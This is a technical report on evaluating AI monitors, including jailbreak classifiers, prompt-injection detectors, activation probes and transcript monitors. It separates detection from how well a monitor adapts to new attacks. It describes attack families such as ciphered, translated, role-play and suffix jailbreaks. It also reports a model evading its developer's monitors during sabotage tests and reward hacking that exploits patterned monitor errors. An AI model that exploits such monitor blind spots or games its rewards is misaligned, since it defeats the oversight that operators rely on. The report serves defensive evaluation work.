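# Measuring detection and adaptation separately when evaluating AI monitors

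## What a monitor does and what it means for one to adapt

An AI monitor is a classifier that reads the inputs, outputs or actions of an AI model and flags whatever looks like an attack, or like misbehaviour by the model. Companies that run large language models also use monitors because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not stop every attacker. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason Google DeepMind built monitors for its Gemini models.

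People usually judge a monitor on a fixed benchmark, a set of labelled attacks and harmless examples. Attackers keep inventing techniques after the benchmark is complete, and detectors lose accuracy as attacks change, so a monitor's operator has to repair it, probably more than once. How well a monitor catches the attacks in a benchmark is separate from how easily its operator can repair it, and a test of one is a poor guide to the other.

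### What monitors read

The most familiar monitors guard chat services against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. In this setting the user is the attacker, and a jailbreak classifier reads the user's prompt and often the model's reply. The operator decides what happens after a flag. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a system that reroutes flagged requests from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

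In prompt injection, by contrast, the user is innocent and a third party plants instructions in something the model will read on the user's behalf, such as an email or a web page. Microsoft's documentation for its Prompt Shields filter makes the same distinction between "user prompt attacks" and "document attacks". The danger is greatest for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as an email search or a payment system. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) studies small detectors that screen every tool output before the agent sees it. If a detector flags an output, the system drops it or stops the task and asks a human, so a false alarm leaves the user's task unfinished. One detector in the study gave its highest possible score to a harmless message confirming a password change.

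A transcript monitor reads the record of an agent's work (the tool calls, their results and sometimes the agent's written reasoning) and looks for actions that nobody authorised, such as sabotage of the code the agent is supposed to repair. "Attack" in this setting means the agent's own harmful action, whether or not an outsider prompted it. Such monitoring is now part of ordinary deployment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the company monitors all tool-using work by the publicly deployed model for signs of misalignment.

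### How developers build them

Many monitors are fine-tuned classifiers. The developer continues training an existing language model on labelled attacks and harmless examples, which changes the model's weights until its output separates the two groups. Their sizes vary widely. Liu's smallest detector has 68 million parameters, while Llama Guard 4, a Meta safety classifier that *AprielGuard* (2025) describes, has 12 billion.

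A prompted language model needs no training. The developer writes instructions about what to flag, appends the text to be examined, and asks for a verdict or a number. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026) built an injection monitor this way in *AgentWatcher*, with explicit rules for what counts as an injection. For transcripts, the usual output is a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The instructions in *Back to Basics* (2026) define 100 as certainty that the agent did something unacceptable and 50 as having no idea, and suggest reading the score as a probability. Liu got a finer-grained score from a yes-or-no question by taking the probability that the model's answer begins with "Yes" relative to the probability that it begins with "No".

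The cheapest design to run is a probe. As a language model processes each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as its input. In the simplest case, the linear probe, the score is

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w holds one learned weight for each number in the list, b is a learned constant, and the function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The monitored model has already done the expensive computation. Checking everything with a second, comparably capable language model could double the cost of the service, as Kramár and colleagues point out. More elaborate probes are still tiny: the one that Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained to catch hacking requests has about 350,000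 parameters and gives a fresh score at every token. The price is dependence on one model. A probe needs access to the activations, and when the operator replaces the model underneath, someone has to train the probe again.

Operators also combine designs. In a cascade, a monitor that uses little compute scores every input and passes only the doubtful cases to one that uses more. Kramár and colleagues used a probe as the first monitor and passed about 8% of inputs to a language model.

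### Scores, thresholds and errors

In this report, a monitor of any design gives each example a suspicion score and flags the example if the score passes a threshold. The table below shows an imaginary jailbreak classifier's scores for ten prompts, five of them attacks.

| Prompt | Label | Score | Flagged at 0.65 | Flagged at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for ransomware | attack | 0.96 | yes | yes |
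| Same request inside a role-play | attack | 0.88 | yes | yes |
| Same request split across a program's functions | attack | 0.71 | yes | yes |
| Student asks how ransomware spreads | harmless | 0.63 | no | yes |
| Request for ransomware in a rare language | attack | 0.42 | no | yes |
| Developer debugs an encryption routine | harmless | 0.35 | no | no |
| Question about a famous computer worm | harmless | 0.22 | no | no |
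| Request for ransomware in a cipher | attack | 0.15 | no | no |
| Request for a soup recipe | harmless | 0.08 | no | no |
| Letter to a landlord | harmless | 0.03 | no | no |

The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that the monitor flags. At a threshold of 0.65, it flags three out of five, or 60%, and the miss rate is the remaining 40%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless examples that the monitor flags, which is zero at this threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 raises the detection rate to 80%, but it also raises the false-positive rate to 20% because the monitor now flags the student's question. The right threshold depends on how many false alarms the operator will tolerate. The false-positive budget is the largest share of harmless traffic that the operator allows the monitor to flag.

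Budgets are usually small, since harmless traffic far outnumbers attacks. With a budget of 1%, a service that receives a million harmless requests a day could wrongly flag up to 10,000 of them. Liu reports detection at 1% false positives for this reason. Alfano and colleagues allowed 5% on a deliberately difficult set of harmless transcripts, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set their jailbreak classifiers at Anthropic to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chat queries. The right figure depends on what happens after a flag. In a cascade by Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage could flag roughly a tenth of all traffic because a flag there led only to a closer look.

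AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, with a tie counting as half. The table contains 25 pairs of an attack and a harmless prompt. The three highest-scoring attacks each outscore all five harmless prompts, the rare-language request outscores four, and the ciphered request outscores two. The attack therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.84. A monitor that scored at random would get about 0.5, and one that ranked every attack above every harmless prompt would get 1. Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, it includes many that no operator could use in practice.

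### Ways to change a monitor after a new attack

Suppose the ciphered request in the table is the first sign of a new attack family, a group of attacks that share one technique. The operator has roughly five options, listed here in increasing order of the resources they require, though the exact order depends on the system.

1. Move the threshold. This is recalibration, the narrowest kind of adaptation: the operator changes the cut-off or the scaling of the scores and leaves the model alone. Anthropic can widen or narrow a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. In the table, a threshold low enough to catch the ciphered request also flags three of the five harmless prompts.

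2. Add examples to the prompt. A language model used as a monitor can take account of new attacks that appear in its instructions. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested a version that looks up the five stored attacks most similar to the incoming prompt and shows them to the monitor. Rewriting the monitor's rules is a close relative. According to *LPG* (2026), some recent guard models accept a written policy along with each request, so a change of policy requires no retraining.

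3. Refit a small head on fixed features. The "head" is the last step of a classifier, the part that turns a numerical description of the text into a score. Peng and colleagues kept an existing model that converts prompts into such descriptions and trained only a logistic regression on top. Refitting a linear probe is the same operation with activations as the features.

4. Fine-tune the monitor. Now the training changes the model's own weights. The computing can be modest: the developers of *DecipherGuard* (2025) fine-tuned a guard model with 8 billion parameters in 58 minutes on two consumer graphics cards, using a method that trains a small set of added weights. People's time is often the larger expense. For Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts, prepared new training data, retrained the classifier and checked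 the result, over several weeks. Too many false alarms prompted that update, not a new attack, but an attack could call for the same steps.

5. Replace the model. Sometimes the monitor cannot see what it would need to see. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could disguise a harmful reply so that it made sense only beside the question, which defeated a classifier that read replies in isolation. They switched to a design that reads each reply together with its prompt, and in a later version they also moved to a newer base model. A replacement brings a new round of training, calibration and testing.

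After any change to the model or its prompt, the operator should set the threshold again, since the scores of harmless traffic may have shifted too. Otherwise a monitor can appear to have learned the new attack when it is only flagging more of everything. After fine-tuning their classifier, Peng and colleagues guarded against this by choosing a new threshold that kept the refusal rate the same.

An update procedure is the rule that turns a monitor and some new examples into a revised monitor. It includes the choice from the list above and any other steps, such as preparing the examples. Peng and colleagues, for instance, had a language model write many variants of each observed attack before they updated anything. The same monitor could do better or worse without that step, so a result about adaptation applies to a monitor and an update procedure together.

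### Detection, robustness and adaptation

Detection is the monitor's performance as shipped, before anyone has changed it in response to a new attack. The figures computed from the table measure detection. They hold for those ten prompts and may hold for similar ones.

Robustness is how well a monitor holds up when the monitor stays the same and an attacker keeps revising an attack to get past it. An attack revised this way is an adaptive attack. Scores on fixed benchmarks tend to overstate a monitor's robustness. Liu tested only ready-made attacks from public benchmarks and therefore treats the detection rates as upper bounds. Kramár and colleagues report that their own probes did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. With transcript monitors, the agent itself may evade detection. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors when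 testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage.

Adaptation here means that the defender updates a monitor in response to a new attack. We measure it by the performance the monitor reaches after an update based on examples of that attack, relative to the examples, time and labour the update took. The term can be confusing because in an "adaptive attack" the attacker adapts. Peng and colleagues contrast the traditional aim of a static system that resists every attack with a policy of watching for new attacks and responding quickly.

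Fable 5 is a real example. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get it to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the US government knew of the method by June 12. On June 30, Anthropic announced a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure is an adaptation result, and it means little unless it is reported with the weeks of work and the extra false alarms that came with it. It doesn't measure robustness, because it applies only to the technique in Amazon's report and not to whatever an attacker might try next.

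This report is about detection and adaptation, but robustness affects both. An attacker who can easily revise an attack lowers the detection rate in practice, forces more frequent updates and may make each update ineffective soon after it goes live. To account for this, Peng and colleagues also tested updated monitors on altered versions of the attacks, such as requests in Morse code after the monitor had seen examples in other codes.

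Suppose an operator has to choose between two monitors that each catch 90% of the attacks in the same benchmark at a false-positive rate of 1%. A new family of ciphered requests appears, and both monitors miss nearly all of it. After an afternoon of fine-tuning on twenty examples, one monitor catches 85% of the new family with no increase in false alarms, while the other catches 40% and begins to miss attacks it used to catch. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with the benchmark scores. What would the operator have to measure beforehand to know which monitor to choose?

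## Why monitors with equal benchmark scores can adapt differently

The 90% scores would not help the operator choose, because they contain no information about the coming update. The operator would have to know what each monitor computes about an input and which parts of that computation the update can change.

### The monitor and its update procedure

Write f₀ for a monitor as shipped and A for its update procedure. When a new attack family appears, the operator collects a set of examples, S, and the procedure produces a revised monitor:

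f₁ = A(f₀, S)

At a given false-positive rate, the benchmark score depends only on f₀ and the benchmark's attacks. The adaptation result is the detection rate of f₁ on further attacks from the new family, so it also depends on A and on those attacks. A method here means the pair (f₀, A).

A benchmark score therefore places no limit on adaptation. For any monitor f₀, one method could pair it with a procedure that ignores the examples and returns f₀ unchanged, while another could pair it with a procedure that fine-tunes it. The two methods get the same score on every benchmark because they start with the same monitor. Once the new attack appears, the first method still misses whatever it missed before, while the second may come to catch nearly all of it. A method with a low score can also adapt well, since its procedure may replace f₀ with a better model. Adaptation is limited by the attacks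 themselves, because if nothing distinguishes an attack from harmless traffic, no monitor can catch it without flagging the harmless traffic too.

Equal benchmark scores also don't show whether different starting monitors will adapt in the same way. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) explains that training the same architecture on the same data can produce many models with different weights that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. These models often behave very differently in deployment. A benchmark score measures how many examples a monitor got right, but not which properties of the text it relied on.

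The argument so far is purely logical. It shows that monitors with equal benchmark scores can score differently after an update, but not how often they do or by how much.

### Features, and procedures that can use them

A feature is any number that a monitor computes from its input. An update can succeed only if some feature, or combination of features, differs between the new attacks and harmless traffic, and the update procedure can change how much weight the monitor gives it.

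Suppose the first feature measures how openly harmful the wording is, and the second measures how strange the text looks. Among harmless inputs, the two features are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Attacks have the same spread around different centres. The old attacks use blatant wording in ordinary-looking text, so they centre on (3.6, 0). The new ones use a cipher, which hides most of the wording but looks strange, so they centre on (1, 3.45).

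Two methods, Shift and Refit, ship monitors that use only the first feature, and the operator's false-positive budget is 1%. A standard normal value exceeds 2.33 one time in a hundred, so both monitors get a threshold of 2.33. Writing Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution below z, the detection rates are

- old attacks: Φ(3.6 − 2.33) = Φ(1.27) ≈ 90%
- new attacks: Φ(1 − 2.33) = Φ(−1.33) ≈ 9%

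The monitors tie on both the old and new attacks, so an operator who tested them against the cipher on the day it appeared would have no reason to prefer either.

Shift can only move its threshold. If the operator raises the false-positive budget to 5%, the threshold drops to 1.64 and detection of the new attacks rises to 26%. Detecting 90% of them would require a threshold of −0.28, which would flag 61% of harmless traffic. More examples would not help, because a higher value on the first feature is always stronger evidence of a new attack, so a threshold is already the best rule for that feature alone.

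Refit can put weight on both features. The best weights for the new attacks are proportional to their centre, which gives the score

s = (x₁ + 3.45x₂) / 3.59

where x₁ and x₂ are the two features. Dividing by 3.59, the distance of the new attacks' centre from zero, keeps the harmless scores standard normal, so the threshold stays at 2.33. New attacks now average 3.59, and the monitor catches 90% of them at the original 1% budget. But old attacks average only 3.6/3.59, or about 1, and detection of those falls from 90% to 9%. The update has exchanged one blind spot for another.

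A better procedure would take the old attacks into account. One option is a single score that weights both kinds of attack equally, which catches about 71% of each. Another is to keep both the old and new rules, give each half of the budget, and flag anything that meets either rule. At 0.5%, the threshold is 2.58, and each rule catches Φ(1.02), or about 85%, of the attacks it was built for.

| Update | False-positive rate | Detection, old attacks | Detection, new attacks |
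|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 90% | 9% |
| Shift, with a larger budget | 5% | 97% | 26% |
| Refit to the new attacks only | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Refit with one score for both kinds | 1% | 71% | 71% |
| Refit with both rules kept | at most 1% | 85% | 85% |

Every row starts from the same monitor with the same benchmark score.

These figures assume that Refit knows exactly where the new attacks centre. In practice it would have to estimate this from examples, and here two monitors may differ even if both compute the useful feature. Suppose the procedure sets the weights to the average of n new attacks, and the monitor computes d features in total. The new attacks' average score is then roughly

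m² / √(m² + d/n)

with m = 3.59. For two features and twenty examples, the estimate is nearly perfect and detection is about 89%. Now add 998 features that carry no signal. Averaging twenty examples leaves a little random error in each of the thousand weights, and together these errors swamp the two weights that matter. Detection drops to about 24%, and the monitor would need some 550 examples to reach 85%. Real procedures use various tricks to suppress useless features, so the numbers are only illustrative. Still, this is one way in which two monitors could receive the same afternoon of fine-tuning and finish at 85% and 40%.

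Real monitors can also lack the feature entirely. The Anthropic classifier that read replies without their questions probably lacked it. Refitting could do little for a classifier without the feature.

### Judges that tied before training and held up differently

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared monitors for reward hacking before and during a model's training. In reward hacking, a model earns reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, by reinforcement learning in three settings. They compared judges in the coding setting, repeating each 400-step training run with ten random seeds.

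The model earned 3.0 points for code that passed every test and 0.5 for code that compiled. A loophole let it replace the tests with its own. A monitor read each response, and the model lost 3.0 points whenever the monitor flagged one. Some of the monitors were "judges", prompted language models that give a score from 0 to 10. Before training, the researchers tested four of them on 1,577 labelled responses, with thresholds meant to keep false positives to 5%.

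| Judge | Accuracy | Detection rate | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 85.7% | 67.3% | 3.5% | 0.820 |
| GLM 5.1 | 85.2% | 67.0% | 4.2% | 0.838 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87.1% | 84.2% | 11.1% | 0.884 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.3% | 87.1% | 4.7% | 0.909 |

Of the four, only Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 are convincingly tied. Wong and colleagues describe all four as similar, which understates Kimi K2.5's performance. Despite the tie, with the loophole closed, models trained under GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, while models trained under Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%, only a little better than before training. The more capable judges generally lost less accuracy during the runs.

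The researchers also showed the other judges the responses from the first three runs under Qwen3 235B. Qwen3 235B's accuracy had dropped by 43% in those runs. Accuracy dropped by 34% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 33% for Kimi K2.5 and 30% for GLM 5.1, although none of them had been used in the training. The intervals are too wide to rank those three (GLM 5.1's runs from 12% to 48%), but Kimi K2.5's higher starting accuracy evidently did not prevent a large drop.

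A second experiment suggests why accuracy was such a poor guide. It used artificial monitors, made by flipping some of the true labels at random so that the monitors were right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time. The 90% and 70% versions matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both at suppressing reward hacking and at preserving what the model learned. Random errors have no pattern, so the model could not learn to produce responses that the monitor would miss.

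Under the 90% artificial monitor, a response that exploits the loophole receives 3.5 points but loses 3.0 nine times in ten, for an average of 0.8. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and averages about 1.25 points after false alarms, so the model gets more reward on average by being honest. If a real monitor is also 90% accurate but its misses are concentrated in one kind of response, the model can learn to give mostly that kind, and its average reward from cheating rises back towards 3.5.

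This study shows that the judges differed in robustness, but not that they differ in adaptation, because they stayed fixed while the model under training changed. Patterned errors may make a monitor less robust but easier to improve, since an attacker can exploit the pattern and updating the monitor can correct it. If a monitor's misses are truly random, the missed attacks have nothing in common for a refit to use. A judge that held up well in these runs could therefore be harder to improve than one that failed badly.

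The evidence on robustness is fairly narrow. It comes from one small model, and Wong and colleagues want more judges tested before anyone relies on the link between robustness and capability. Letting the judges reason before they answered helped Qwen3 235B but hurt GLM 5.1, so there is no simple rule yet for choosing a robust judge.

### Published comparisons before and after an update

A direct test of unequal adaptation would take two different monitors with equal benchmark scores, update both with the same examples, and evaluate them on new attacks from the same family at equal false-positive rates. No published study appears to do all of this, though a few come close.

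*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang et al., 2026) compares ways of updating one guard model, Qwen3-8B. One procedure fine-tunes the guard with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The other leaves the weights unchanged and builds a memory of written notes. Each note pairs the signs of an attack with the signs of a harmless request that resembles it, and the guard consults the relevant notes before it decides. For each of six jailbreak techniques, the researchers updated the guard on the other five and then tested it on the one withheld. They also ran a version of the memory that kept learning during the test.

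| Update | Attacks that succeeded (average) | Harmless requests refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.9% | 17.5–20.4% | 88.9 |
| Memory, frozen before the test | 23% | 2.5–5.0% | 84.8 |
| Memory, still learning | 12.7% | 3.6–5.4% | 90.9 |

F1 here combines the share of attacks stopped with the share of harmless requests let through. The guard on its own had an F1 of 60.5 in a separate test with a slightly different mix of attacks. The two procedures changed the same guard in different ways. Fine-tuning made it refuse many more requests, harmful and harmless alike, and Choi and colleagues conclude that it had not learned to recognise the withheld attacks. The same pattern appeared on XSTest, an outside collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, where the guard refused 16.0% of prompts before any update, 9.1% with the memory and 52.5% after fine-tuning.

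It's harder to say which procedure adapted better, because the false-refusal rates are far apart and a different threshold might change the order. The memory that kept learning also saw examples of the withheld attack, which the fine-tuned guard never did, so the frozen memory is the fairer comparison. It let through many more attacks than the guard but refused far fewer harmless requests. This is good evidence that A matters, but weaker evidence of how much it matters at a fixed false-positive rate.

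Peng and colleagues also built several procedures on a single guard. The gaps between these procedures depended on whether the test used the original or altered attacks.

The reverse design keeps the update procedure fixed and varies the monitor. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) applied the same LoRA updates to their own guard, built on the 137-million-parameter GPT-2, and to two versions of Llama Guard 3. They fed in jailbreaks one at a time and measured detection on 50 held-out prompts for each of ten attack types. The GPT-2 guard reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard.

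That fits the explanation based on features. During its original training, the GPT-2 guard had an extra objective that pushed its responses to jailbreak prompts away from its responses to ordinary ones, so it may already have computed something useful about unfamiliar attacks. But the guards did not perform equally on ordinary prompts after the updates, when the GPT-2 guard had an F1 of 85% and the larger Llama Guard had 80%. "Best" also means each guard's own best, so a guard that levels off early at a poor detection rate could seem to adapt quickly. When Yang and colleagues kept their own guard and varied the update procedure, LoRA and full fine-tuning both reached a median of 100% on the new attacks, though full fine-tuning reduced performance on ordinary prompts more.

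*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing how different monitor designs adapt when they start with equal scores. Its positive examples are conversations with serious real-world consequences rather than attacks, but the method also applies to detecting attacks. Probes trained on synthetic data performed about as well as medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the task, but worse than a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers then trained the probes further on examples from the settings where they would be used. Thirty-two examples already helped, and with more, the probes outperformed Llama-3.3-70B.

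McKenzie and colleagues did not give the fine-tuned language models the same examples as the probes. They list this as a limitation and leave open whether probes or language models would gain more, which is the comparison an operator would want. The experiment shows that probes can learn from a few examples, but not that they learn faster than another monitor with the same starting score.

### Whether a better score predicts better adaptation

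An operator might choose monitors by benchmark score, betting that good models tend to be good at most things, including learning. The bet is reasonable, and image recognition offers some support for it. Researchers in that field have long trained networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then adapted them to other collections. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) reports a correlation of 0.96 between a network's ImageNet accuracy and its accuracy after fine-tuning on other tasks. If AI monitors behaved the same way, an operator should choose a monitor that scores 95% over one that scores 60%.

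But the operator's problem is a tie, or something near it, and a correlation over a wide range of scores says much less about a narrow one. Suppose the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter everywhere. If r is the correlation over the full range, and the monitors under consideration have only a fraction k of the full spread in benchmark scores, the correlation among them is

r′ = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

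Suppose benchmark scores and adapted performance have a correlation of r = 0.96 across all the models. Among models whose benchmark scores have only k = 0.1 times the full standard deviation, the correlation is about 0.32. When models have exactly equal scores, k is zero and the score can't predict which of them will perform better after adaptation. Their adapted performance still varies around the regression line, with a standard deviation 28% as large as that across all the models.

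The image results show something like this weakening among the most accurate models. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) found strong trends across all its networks, but the trends became less certain above 70% ImageNet accuracy. *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (2021) looked at thousands of vision models learning new tasks from 25 examples per class. As accuracy on the original task rose, accuracy on the new tasks levelled off.

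The update procedure can also change which model adapts better. *Rethinking Supervised Pre-training for Better Downstream Transferring* (2021) includes an ordinary supervised network with 75.5% accuracy on ImageNet and a network trained without labels, by a method called BYOL, with 72.4%. When the researchers refitted only a linear classifier on top of each network, BYOL averaged 70.2% on nine new datasets and the supervised network 65.2%. When they fine-tuned the same networks in full, the supervised one led by 84.3% to 82.5%. The network with the higher ImageNet score therefore adapted better only under full fine-tuning.

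None of these are AI monitors, and none of the new tasks came from an adversary, so they can't settle the question for monitors. That would take a study of a few dozen monitors of different designs and several attack families that none of them had seen. The study would score every monitor on a benchmark, update each one with the same examples and the same false-positive budget, and then test it on fresh attacks. The objection would be right if benchmark scores predicted the results even among monitors that scored within a few points of each other, on attack families that weren't used to find the relationship, and under more than one update procedure.

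Such a study should also record how well each monitor caught the new attack family before the update. A monitor that already catches 60% of these attacks will probably do well afterwards even if it learned little, so a benchmark score might predict detection after the update only because it predicts detection before it. Measuring both would show whether strong monitors learn more from the same examples or were already catching more of the attacks.

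## Measuring detection on a fixed benchmark

A study like that needs trustworthy scores for the monitors as shipped, and so does an operator who thinks two monitors are tied. Getting such scores from a fixed benchmark takes six steps:

1. Collect harmless traffic and split it into one part for setting the threshold and another for testing.
2. Set the false-positive budget.
3. Set the threshold on the first part of the harmless traffic, then freeze it.
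4. Run the monitor on the attacks and report each attack family separately.
5. Give a confidence interval with every rate.
6. Keep some attack families away from the monitor throughout, so that they are still new when the adaptation test begins.

### Choosing the harmless traffic

The evaluator sets the threshold at the score that only the budgeted share of harmless examples exceeds. This step uses no attacks, so a poor choice of harmless examples distorts every later number.

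Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested whether thresholds set on curated prompts hold up on prompts from real users. They ran four detectors that read a language model's internal computations, and a simpler baseline that measures how improbable the text is, on four open-weight chat models and twelve jailbreak families. They set each threshold on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, with a false-positive budget of 5%, and then applied it to harmless prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. One detector, MTK, which compares the model's activations on a prompt with those on 1,600 stored reference prompts, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the real prompts, depending on the chat model. On a second collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5% budget.

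With only 200 prompts, chance alone could push the rate up to about 9%, but most combinations exceeded that. When the researchers set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of real prompts, MTK produced fewer false alarms, so sample size wasn't the main problem. The rate was high partly because MTK's reference prompts also included some from Dolly, which gave other Dolly prompts unusually low scores and pulled the threshold down.

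A threshold that is too low also inflates the detection rate. On Llama 2 with the Dolly threshold, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across the twelve families but flagged 23.6% of harmless real prompts. With a threshold set on real prompts, detection fell to 57.0% and the false-positive rate fell to 5.4%.

The best source of harmless examples is therefore the operator's own recent traffic. It will contain some unnoticed attacks, which push the threshold up, so someone should read the highest-scoring examples and remove any real attacks.

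Ordinary traffic contains few of the harmless requests that most resemble attacks, so the evaluator should collect a set of these and report the results on it separately. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, did this for prompt-injection detectors. Their best detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, scored 0.988 on the main test by F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. It flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 31% of 872 harmless prompts about security and related topics, drawn from public collections. A simpler detector wrongly flagged a request for help writing instructions that would resist hijacking. Because the researchers selected prompts on difficult topics, the 31% does not predict the rate on ordinary traffic, but a company whose customers work in security might see a similar rate.

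The hard examples should also come from a different source than the monitor's training data. Shire and Kim wrote another 600 harmless prompts, and DeBERTa flagged 48% of them. After they added 419 similar prompts to its training data, its false-positive rate dropped to 0.1% on the 600 but stayed at 31% on the public prompts. An evaluator who had tested only the hand-written prompts would have concluded that the false-positive problem was solved.

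### Setting the budget

A false-positive budget should specify its unit, such as messages or transcripts. Suppose a monitor reads every message in an agent's transcript and wrongly flags 1% of them, independently. In a harmless transcript of 70 messages, it has about an even chance of raising at least one false alarm, since 1 − 0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.51. If a single flag stops the agent, the budget should apply to whole transcripts rather than individual messages.

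The budget can also affect which monitor looks better. On Llama 3, with thresholds from real prompts, Tehabsim and colleagues found that MTK caught an average of 74% of attacks across the twelve families at a 5% budget, compared with 68% for a linear probe. At 1%, MTK caught 17% and the probe 42%. An operator with a 1% budget would have chosen the wrong detector by relying on either the 5% comparison or AUROC, which was 0.962 for MTK and 0.938 for the probe. The probe's 42% was the highest average at 1% for any of the four internal detectors on any chat model.

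Estimating what share of flags will be real attacks helps a team choose the budget. Shire and Kim calculate that 89% of DeBERTa's flags would be correct if one input in ten were an attack, but only 7% if one in a thousand were. At the lower rate, a team that can review 100 flags a day would find about seven attacks. F1 also changes with the proportion of attacks, so an F1 score from a benchmark that is half attacks doesn't apply to live traffic.

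### Freezing the threshold

If the evaluator chooses the threshold after seeing the test results, the score will tend to be too high, because the choice exploits chance features of the test set. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) compared choosing the threshold on the test data with freezing it beforehand. They used a strict timing measure that credits a monitor only if its first flag comes between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attack. For one of the two threats, choosing the threshold on the test data raised this measure by about 12 percentage points on average, while the plain detection rate hardly changed. For the other threat, the timing measure rose by less than one point. The size of this bias is hard to predict, so it's safer to freeze the threshold every time.

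A threshold set on a small sample of harmless prompts is unreliable. With 200 prompts and a 1% budget, the monitor can flag at most two, so the threshold sits at the third-highest score. Even if the sample is representative, the false-positive rate on future traffic could plausibly be from 0.3% to 3.6%. With 10,000 prompts, the range narrows to roughly 0.8% to 1.2%. The evaluator should therefore measure the false-positive rate again on the second part of the harmless traffic and report it beside the budget.

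A threshold applies only to the trained copy of the monitor it was chosen for. Shire and Kim trained DeBERTa five times with different random seeds and, for each copy, chose the threshold that maximised F1 on separate data. The thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although the copies' F1 scores were almost identical.

Some monitors have no useful threshold that fits the budget. A language model that scores transcripts from 1 to 10 may give a 10 to many harmless transcripts, and no threshold can separate those from the attacks that also got a 10. Pramod and colleagues ran three main monitors on two threats with Gemma 4. In five of the six cases, the only threshold that met a 2% budget flagged nothing.

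Counting a monitor's distinct scores is worth doing before any of this, and it requires no labels. In one of their runs, a monitor's AUROC was 0.500, no better than chance, because the model had used up its allowed output on reasoning before it gave a score. With reasoning switched off, the AUROC was 0.967. The faulty run produced only 10 distinct scores, compared with 303 in the working one.

### Reporting each attack family

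An average score can hide a type of attack that the monitor barely detects. The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues contains about 6,200 agent transcripts and covers two threats. One is prompt injection, and the other is decomposition, in which a user splits a harmful task into requests that look innocent on their own. A monitor that read the whole conversation and judged the intent behind it had an AUROC of 0.960 on decomposition but 0.521, close to chance, on injection. On a benchmark with nine decomposition attacks for every injection, its average weighted by attack count would be 0.92.

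The monitor failed because it was told to judge the content of the conversation. Every injection transcript in the benchmark contains a malicious instruction, including the harmless transcripts, in which the agent ignores it, so the instruction's presence doesn't distinguish harmful transcripts from harmless ones. When the researchers told the monitor to judge the agent's latest action instead, its AUROC was 0.985 on injection and 0.952 on decomposition. The original monitor might have done well if the harmless transcripts had contained no injections, so even a single family's score depends on which harmless examples the evaluator compares it with.

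A high AUROC for a family does not guarantee a high detection rate at a given threshold either. The table shows some of Tehabsim and colleagues' results for MTK on Llama 2, with the threshold set on real prompts at a 5% budget.

| Attack family | AUROC | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN (automatically evolved templates) | 0.969 | 93.6% |
| SAA (added suffixes) | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| PAIR (rewriting by a second language model) | 0.936 | 76.8% |
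| Zulu (translation) | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| Average of all twelve families | 0.935 | 57.0% |

PAIR and SAA have nearly the same AUROC, but MTK catches most PAIR attacks and few SAA attacks. SAA scores cluster just below the threshold. AUROC is high because they exceed the scores of most harmless prompts, but they remain below those of the top 5%. Lowering the threshold raised the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% and detection of SAA from 11.4% to 100%. A separate recalibration test is needed to determine whether adjusting the threshold can fix detection of a given attack family.

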